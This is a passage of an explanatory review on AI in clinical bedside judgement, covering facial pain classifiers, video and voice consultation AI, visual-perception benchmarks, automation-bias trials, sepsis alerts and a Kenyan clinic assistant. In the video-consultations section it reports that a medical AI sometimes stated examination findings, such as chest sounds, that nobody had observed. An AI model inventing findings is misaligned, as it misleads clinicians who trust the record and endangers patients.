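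Pain is harder to label when the patient can't speak. In intensive care, nurses often score it partly from the face, giving 0 for a relaxed face, 1 for a tense one and 2 for a grimace. For *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression* (2022), Wu, Liu and colleagues filmed 341 patients at a Taiwanese hospital from one or two metres away, often before and after procedures such as clearing an airway. They used the 746 clips of the 63 patients who had shown all three expressions.

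The video program separated relaxed faces from grimacing ones with an accuracy of about 88%, and relaxed faces from tense or grimacing ones with about 81%. When it had to label faces as relaxed, tense or grimacing, it was right about 61% of the time. The 88% comes from a test in which relaxed and grimacing faces were about equally common. Across the whole project, nurses scored 5,717 clips as relaxed and only 382 as grimacing. At the same accuracy, the program would catch about 335 of those 382 grimaces and raise about 650 false alarms.

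The labels limit this system more than the camera does. Nurses assigned the scores by looking at patients' faces, so the network learned to predict the score a nurse would give. This could save nurses time, but it can't reveal pain in a heavily sedated patient whose face stays slack. Pierson's approach can't be used here because these patients can't report their pain.

Tubes and masks were also a difficulty, so Wu and colleagues cropped each picture to the area between the hairline and the nose. They also left out faces turned more than 30 degrees from the camera. These choices were sensible for detecting a frown, but they excluded the mouth and the turned head, two of the signs that Madrigal-Garcia's group had linked to deterioration on London wards. To imitate the arrival of a new patient, Wu and colleagues withheld the relaxed picture that the program normally used for comparison. Accuracy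 hardly changed, but this was a weaker test than filming patients in another hospital.

Cameras fixed in the room have mostly been used for simpler tasks. In 2019 Serena Yeung and colleagues reported on a program that used depth sensors, which record shapes and distances instead of ordinary pictures, on the walls of intensive care rooms in Utah. It detected when staff moved a patient into or out of a bed or chair, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. This record could show whether patients are getting out of bed often enough, but a depth sensor can't detect that a patient's face has turned grey. In the same year Anis Davoudi and colleagues combined a camera with motion, light and sound sensors in a pilot study in Florida. They found that facial expressions and movements differed between patients with delirium, a state of acute confusion, and those without it. These signs are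 closer to what worries a nurse, but a difference between two small groups doesn't show that the system could provide a dependable alarm.

Some of these programs, including those for coronary disease, cancer survival and knee pain, were tested on new patients. None of the studies measured whether the software changed patients' treatment or improved their outcomes.

### Video consultations

The systems described so far classify a picture or a short clip. Newer ones can hold a conversation and ask the patient to move a lamp or lift an arm. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AI co-clinician in simulated video appointments. Ten hospital doctors in training played the patients in 20 cases and scored each consultation. The 120 consultations were split equally among AI co-clinician, a simpler version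 of it, an OpenAI system and primary care physicians.

AI co-clinician matched the physicians at deciding how urgently a patient needed care. It scored lower than they did on physical examination (51% of the available points, compared with 73%) and on spotting warning signs (67%, compared with 87%). It still did some impressive things, such as noticing that a patient was holding an inhaler too far from the mouth and correcting the technique. In another case it had the patient press below the right ribs while breathing in, a standard test for an inflamed gallbladder.

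It also told a patient to "follow my finger", though it has no finger. When an actor pointed to the navel to show where the pain was, it placed the pain higher up. Most seriously, it sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, such as chest sounds, because they fitted the way the case was going. Microsoft's Gatekeeper also invented findings, but it was playing the patient. An invented finding about a real patient would be worse than a missing one, because the next doctor to read the record would have no reason to check it.

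A few months later, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, reported better results for a video version of AMIE. In 100 cases played by professional actors, its first diagnosis was right 91% of the time, compared with 77% for ten physicians. Independent physicians gave it 74% of the points for perception and examination, compared with 47% for the human doctors. The two studies used different cases and marking schemes, so the rise from the earlier study's 51% to 74% does not measure progress. The human doctors lost points partly because they tended to ask questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination, so their score may understate how well they notice problems with a patient's movements.

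The most useful comparison is with AMIE's text version, which diagnosed the same cases about as accurately without a camera or microphone. Video mainly raised the score for perception and examination, and the actors found the video version easier to use. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the cases were already nearly too easy for the text version, and that in most outpatient visits the history alone is enough to make the diagnosis. They had not written the cases to make the text version fail. The result therefore fits the tie between doctors and text-only AMIE in the urgent care clinic.

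Both studies used actors instead of real patients, so they provide little evidence about the cues in doctors' stories. Actors can limp, wince or breathe fast, but they can't turn grey at will. Nagda and colleagues left out conditions that actors could not portray, such as skin diseases.

They also ran separate automated tests on short clips, some from public sources. The full system scored 88% on pain behaviour and 75% on skin findings, but only 29% on mood and facial expressiveness, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid flickering of the eyes that can indicate a problem in the brain or inner ear. Given its score on mood, this version might well have missed the lowered gaze of Chida's patient. The difficulty is partly that the component of AMIE that talks to the patient processes only the last five seconds of video, so that it can answer within about three seconds. A slower program keeps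 a list of observations from a longer stretch. AMIE also waits for a pause before speaking, so it can't interrupt a patient who is doing a test wrongly.

### Hearing distress and ignoring it

Sound has had a better test than video, on real patients. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an automated service, made by the company Ufonia, that phones patients for routine follow-up of eye conditions. About 59% of patients' utterances were one or two words long. A system that receives only the transcript has to treat identical answers alike, but one patient sounded frustrated when saying "Some of the time" and another did not.

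People had labelled 39 one-word replies in 30 calls as frustrated. Each of five language models caught only three or four of them from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 when it was given the audio and told to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four when it was given the audio with a neutral instruction that was also used for the text. The audio contained the cue both times, and only the instruction changed. The extra catches did not make the model clearly more accurate overall, and three other models, one of them a newer Gemini, did worse with sound than with the transcript. Frustration is not illness, though an annoyed patient may hang up before mentioning a symptom.

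A model can also detect a cue and then fail to use it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller, a synthetic voice, was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call as routine in all five attempts. But when the researchers played the opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four reliably told the crying version from the calm one. When the researchers told the systems to pay attention to the voice and not rely on the words alone, the systems kept the line open in one call out of 20.

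*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found much the same using 183 scenarios in which the sound changed but the words did not. Only 11 of 23 systems acted on the sound enough to outperform a system given only the words. Most of the leading systems' misses involved cues they had detected, and nearly all the successes came when the instructions stated the rule, for example that a frightened voice calls for a particular action.

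These failures reverse the usual form of the no-rules claim, because the rule "if someone is crying and says they're fine, don't hang up" is easy to state. The microphone records the crying and most of the systems can identify it, but they don't readily treat it as evidence against what the caller says. An experienced nurse does this without instructions. A developer could write many such rules, but someone would have to think of each one first, and the crying caller shows that even a stated rule may not work.

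### Mistakes that people seldom make

Current general-purpose models are stronger than the ones in AMIE, but visual perception is still their weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also showed consistent weaknesses on tasks people find easy.

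More reasoning time doesn't fix this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had more of it, the share of problems it solved every time rose by 42 percentage points for mathematical and rule-following problems, but by only three for visual ones. Reasoning can't restore a detail the model missed in the image. The most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. Both video systems misjudged positions or directions. AI co-clinician misplaced the pain, and AMIE failed to notice that a patient was moving the left knee instead of the right. Partly hidden objects also caused mistakes, and a hospital patient is often half covered by blankets, tubes and a mask.

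The exam doesn't rule out using cameras. Its pictures are everyday scenes, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail in general. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while people answered 91% of a sample correctly. But the models were inconsistent. On average, the five best answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each for only 86% of question families.

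Consistency matters a great deal for monitoring. If a system checked a patient every hour with a 3% chance of error each time, it would make at least one mistake on about half of all days, assuming the errors were independent. A nurse who learned that the system often labelled a pillow as a face would soon stop looking at its alerts.

### Skin tone, baselines, touch and consent

Pallor and redness are harder to see in dark skin, on camera as well as in person. A system trained mostly on light-skinned faces may make the problem worse. Even purpose-built instruments can work less well on dark skin. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and in 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

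More varied training data can help where the cue is a shape rather than a colour. In 2017 Aimé Lumaka and colleagues tested Face2Gene on children with Down syndrome and found that it recognised 80% of the white children but only 37% of the African children. After training on African faces, it recognised 95% of the African children. Nobody has done an equivalent check on most of the systems in this section. The lung cancer study of face age, for instance, had mostly white patients, and its researchers say they can't rule out differences in performance between racial groups.

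A camera also lacks a baseline on the first day. Clinicians often worry because a patient has changed, but a program without earlier images of the patient can compare the face only with other people's. Wu's pain program had a relaxed picture of each patient, whereas a camera installed on admission first records someone who is already ill. A photograph from the patient's phone could provide a baseline, though it might not help much with mild illness, since a healthy picture of the same person seemed to help human raters only a little. Later in the stay, the program can compare the patient's face in the evening with images from that morning, even after the nurse who saw the patient then has gone home.

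Touch and smell are the strongest remaining support for the no-instrument claim, at least for the instruments in these studies. Nagda and colleagues note that no clinician or program can feel a spleen over a video link. In the gallbladder case, AI co-clinician worked around this by using the patient's own hand. That works for a catch in the breath, which the camera can record, but less well for a faint resistance under the fingers that an untrained person wouldn't recognise. Chemical sensors can detect particular substances, as a breathalyser detects alcohol, but none of these systems had one. A nurse can also notice a smell without deciding in advance which one to look for.

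Finally, the studies handled consent very differently. Wu and colleagues obtained it from all their participants, and Ufonia's service asks at the start of every call whether it may use the patient's data for research. Liang and colleagues' hospital ethics committee exempted them from seeking consent for more than 8,000 faces. A camera that runs all day also records staff and visitors, as well as patients using a commode. Hospitals may therefore prefer depth sensors, which protect privacy by discarding the colour and expression that a nurse would use.

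Consent also affects what a program can learn. Patients who are confused, frightened or barely conscious are less able to agree to filming than those who are recovering. Unless a relative can decide for them, the training data will contain too few of these patients, whose faces matter most.

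## What happens to bedside judgement when a system is in use

Cameras still miss much of what an attentive nurse sees, so most decision-support systems rely on clinicians to supply U, the unrecorded information. This works only if clinicians keep looking at patients once a score is on the screen, and if they overrule the score when it is wrong but not when it is right. Researchers have studied how clinicians overrule scores much more than whether they keep looking at patients.

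### Misleading advice on written cases

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without help and six with a model's predictions, and the researchers had made the model systematically biased in three of those six. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

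Without the model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. On these figures, the model would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased. The explanations should have exposed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But they recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be chance.

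Training doctors to be sceptical of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

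In both trials, the clinicians had no bedside cues to help them catch an error. Jabbour's cases did include written examination findings, but these didn't protect most clinicians from the biased predictions. A patient too breathless to finish a sentence might be harder to ignore than a written finding. Because the trials tested how clinicians respond to bad advice about a file, they may overstate how readily clinicians would follow such advice with the patient in front of them.

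### A simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to real practice. The study put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme doses that specialists had checked beforehand. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

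The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion count as stops. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and a hospital would be unlikely to use a system with that error rate. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians with the same habits would stop about 42 of them and 275 safe ones, so only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Stopping a safe recommendation needn't do harm, since the physician's own dose may be just as good.

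The physicians in this study may have resisted bad advice better than Jabbour's clinicians for reasons unrelated to the mannequin. The errors were extreme, the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and they had committed to a dose before seeing the recommendation. Any one of these could explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors resist bad advice better at a bedside than on paper.

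The physicians, who wore eye-tracking glasses, glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but no more often at the monitor or the chart. They noticed that something was odd but did not go back to the clinical information to find out why. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 physicians with usable recordings and compared how long they looked at each object with how much of their view it filled. The physicians looked at the monitor 12.5 times as long as expected by chance, at the AI screen 6.5 times as long, and at the patient 1.3 times as long, which was not clearly above chance.

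The patient was a mannequin, with no worried expression and no usual colour to compare with, so the physicians had good reason to look elsewhere. The same behaviour with a real patient would be alarming. The study also had no condition without the AI screen, so it can't show that the screen drew attention away from the patient. It would be fairly easy to run the study with an actor in the bed and compare physicians with and without the screen.

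Festor's group also had the nurse make up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two of the 38 changed their minds, both junior doctors who had meant to stop the dose and then allowed it. Nobody tested the more useful case, in which a doctor is about to accept bad advice and the nurse objects that the patient looks wrong.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

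Clinicians often overrule decision-support software. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which they overrode between 46% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These rates don't show whether the clinicians were right. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct, and two doctors each dismiss 80. One dismisses only the false alerts, while the other chooses at random and misses, on average, 16 of the 20 patients who needed help.

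Most dismissals of sepsis alerts ought to be correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the current sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record software, on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The correct alerts could still be valuable, because they typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

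False alarms also lead staff to stop reading alerts. In an opinion article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. By contrast, clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals responded to 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis system that nurses and intensive care doctors had helped develop.

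The TREWS records also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the clinicians' verdicts were. Clinicians agreed with 71% of the alerts for patients whom researchers later classified as having sepsis, and with about a quarter of the other alerts. Their agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of nearly 3, which means it added information to the alert. But about one in eight of the patients whose alerts they didn't confirm had sepsis. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

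Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening and at night, and when the patient was younger or lacked the typical symptoms. The patient factors are worrying for anyone who wants bedside judgement to correct the software. A young patient who doesn't look septic tends to reassure doctors, and here that impression was sometimes wrong.

Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work, or concerned a patient who was already being assessed for sepsis or under another team's care. Only the first of these reasons involves clinical judgement. Many of the junior doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. *Barriers and facilitators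 to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, found that nurses and doctors regarded intuition and the visible cues of bedside contact as their advantage over such systems. This is consistent with the studies in which emergency physicians outperformed sepsis scores, but clinicians' belief in their own intuition doesn't show that a particular dismissal was right.

The cues that triage tools lack may matter most when the complaint is an acute neurological one. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared the ratings of two tools designed for patients to use themselves with the urgency levels that triage nurses had recorded in 10,030 emergency cases. Both tools were more likely to rate a patient as less urgent than the nurse had when the complaint was of this kind. The nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs, and the tools had access to neither. A drooping face or a confused manner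 is easier to see than to report, which may explain the pattern. But the nurse's rating was the standard of comparison, so every case in which the nurse was wrong counted against the tools. The tools also worked from past records, so the study could not test whether a nurse would have overruled them correctly.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on live use comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years plus an internship. Penda built AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision.

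*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had used it reviewed a sample of the records and found 32% fewer history-taking errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The history-taking result is relevant to unrecorded information because a prompt to ask another question, or to write down an answer, can move something from U to X. The reviewers had only the records, so they couldn't tell how much of this improvement came from officers asking more questions and how much came from their typing up more of what they already asked.

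At first, officers often ignored the red warnings. The final light was red in 35% to 40% of their visits, about the same as for officers who couldn't see the lights. After Penda improved the tool and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% among officers who could see the lights. A hospital can therefore considerably change how often clinicians overrule a system without changing the underlying model.

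Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to establish that.

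The same trial includes a rare check on whether clinicians overrule software in the right cases. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

The panel approved of between 11% and 35% of the 805 officers who ignored the advice or followed only part of it. The published totals don't give the exact share. It would be 11% (89 officers) if the panel approved of all 195 officers who followed the advice fully, and 35% (284 officers) if it approved of none of them. So the panel considered at least 65% of the decisions to ignore the advice or follow only part of it unjustified.

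The panel had not been in the room, so an officer who ignored a warning because the child was cheerfully running about, but didn't write this down, would have looked careless to them. This probably accounts for some of the 65% but not most of it. Red warnings often concerned matters such as missing vital signs or an unnecessary antibiotic, on which a patient's appearance has little bearing. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival, the patients whose appearance matters most.

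### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software for long enough might lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. The usual evidence, also cited by Agweyu and colleagues, is a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues. It found that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI detected fewer growths than before they started using AI that points out growths on the screen. Because the study was observational, it can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as heavier workloads or different patients.

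Colonoscopy is a visual search, so the result has some relevance to noticing that a patient looks grey. But the colonoscopy software took over the task at which the doctors got worse, whereas staff using a sepsis score still have to look at the patient themselves. If the score weakens bedside skills, it will probably do so indirectly, because a reassuring score gives staff a reason to visit less often or examine less carefully. Participants in the CONCERN simulations feared this, but nobody seems to have measured it.

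The Nairobi results suggest the opposite. Over the course of Korom's study, the share of visits in which officers in the AI group triggered at least one initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%, so they were avoiding problems before the tool flagged them. They may have become better clinicians, or learned what to type to keep the light green. Taking the tool away for a month would help distinguish the two. But someone would have to watch the officers examine patients to measure their examination skills, because their notes would improve in either case.

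### Ways of using the clinician's impression

Doctors can preserve their first impression by recording it before the software's score appears. Festor's physicians recorded their doses first, then changed 46% of their prescriptions after seeing the recommendation. Recording the first opinion clearly didn't stop the recommendation from influencing them, but it made the influence visible. A hospital that kept such records could check whether its doctors' changes tended to help. Festor's study could not, because nobody knows the ideal dose for such patients.

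AI Consult works in a similar order, since it gives advice only after the officer has finished typing in a field. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to go back on it. An opinion formed before seeing the advice is more independent, but may also be harder to give up.

The impression can also be an input to the model, like the gut feeling in Van den Bruel and Thompson's rule for sick children. A formula then weights it consistently, which clinicians are bad at doing. The weight will be right only if the impression is independent of the score. Suppose a score puts a patient's risk at 10%, and a nurse who hasn't seen the score says that the patient looks ill. If past data give that judgement a likelihood ratio of 3, the risk rises to 25%. If the nurse said so only because the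 score was already high, the risk is still 10%, but the program will report 25%. Nurses might also inflate their ratings if they learn that a nine out of ten gets a doctor to come quickly.

A third option is to ask for a judgement only where the model can't separate patients, as in the indistinguishability framework. This takes the least staff time, but the results so far come from past records of patients with bleeding, where the gain was small. In live use, the program sorts patients by their recorded inputs, so a patient with reassuring readings but a grey face may fall into a group that the program handles without asking staff. Staff may also get less practice at judging patients if they are seldom asked to.

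*Learning from Disagreement* proposes using overrides as training data, so that the system gradually learns what clinicians prefer. Clinicians would not have to fill in an extra form. But if most overrides are mistakes, as the panel's verdicts on the Nairobi warnings suggest, the system would learn the mistakes too. To avoid this, it would have to weight each override by how the patient fared afterwards, or by how reliable that clinician had been before.

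None of these studies compared the options with one another on real patients.

### The last word

Many clinicians believe they should always have the final say because they see the patient. They have a good case. Most sepsis alerts are false, Festor's physicians caught most of the dangerous doses, and clinicians' verdicts on TREWS alerts were informative. If a patient's condition depends on something outside X, the person at the bedside may be the only safeguard.

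The argument against letting clinicians override a system without limit is that they do it too often. In the older studies, clinicians who saw a formula's answer would usually have done better to copy it, because they treated too many cases as exceptions. The Nairobi officers departed from advice that was mostly sound. In Jabbour's and Qazi's trials, clinicians also deferred when they shouldn't have, so giving them the final say doesn't guarantee that they will catch a bad recommendation.

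Adding an alarm and cancelling one have very different effects, though both sides tend to treat overriding as a single permission. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate, and a score flags 30 of them and 95 of the other 950. Suppose also that the nurses are exactly as accurate as the score and that their mistakes are independent of its mistakes.

| Rule | Deteriorating patients flagged | Other patients flagged |
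|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Nurses decide and ignore the score | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Nurses can add alarms but not cancel them | 42 of 50 | About 180 of 950 |
| Nurses can cancel alarms but not add them | 18 of 50 | About 10 of 950 |

If the nurses ignore the score, the ward gains nothing from it. Letting them only cancel alarms would remove nearly all the false ones, but the ward would then miss 32 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. Letting them only add alarms would catch 12 more patients than the score alone, with about 85 more false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because nurses and scores both rely on the same vital signs and so make some of the same mistakes.

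A ward could let a worried nurse call for help regardless of the score, as nurses in Douw's review already did, and require anyone who wants to dismiss a red alert to examine the patient first. In this example, that would mean about seven unnecessary calls for each extra patient caught. That number is acceptable if a call brings a doctor to the bedside for five minutes, but far too high if each call takes up an intensive care bed.
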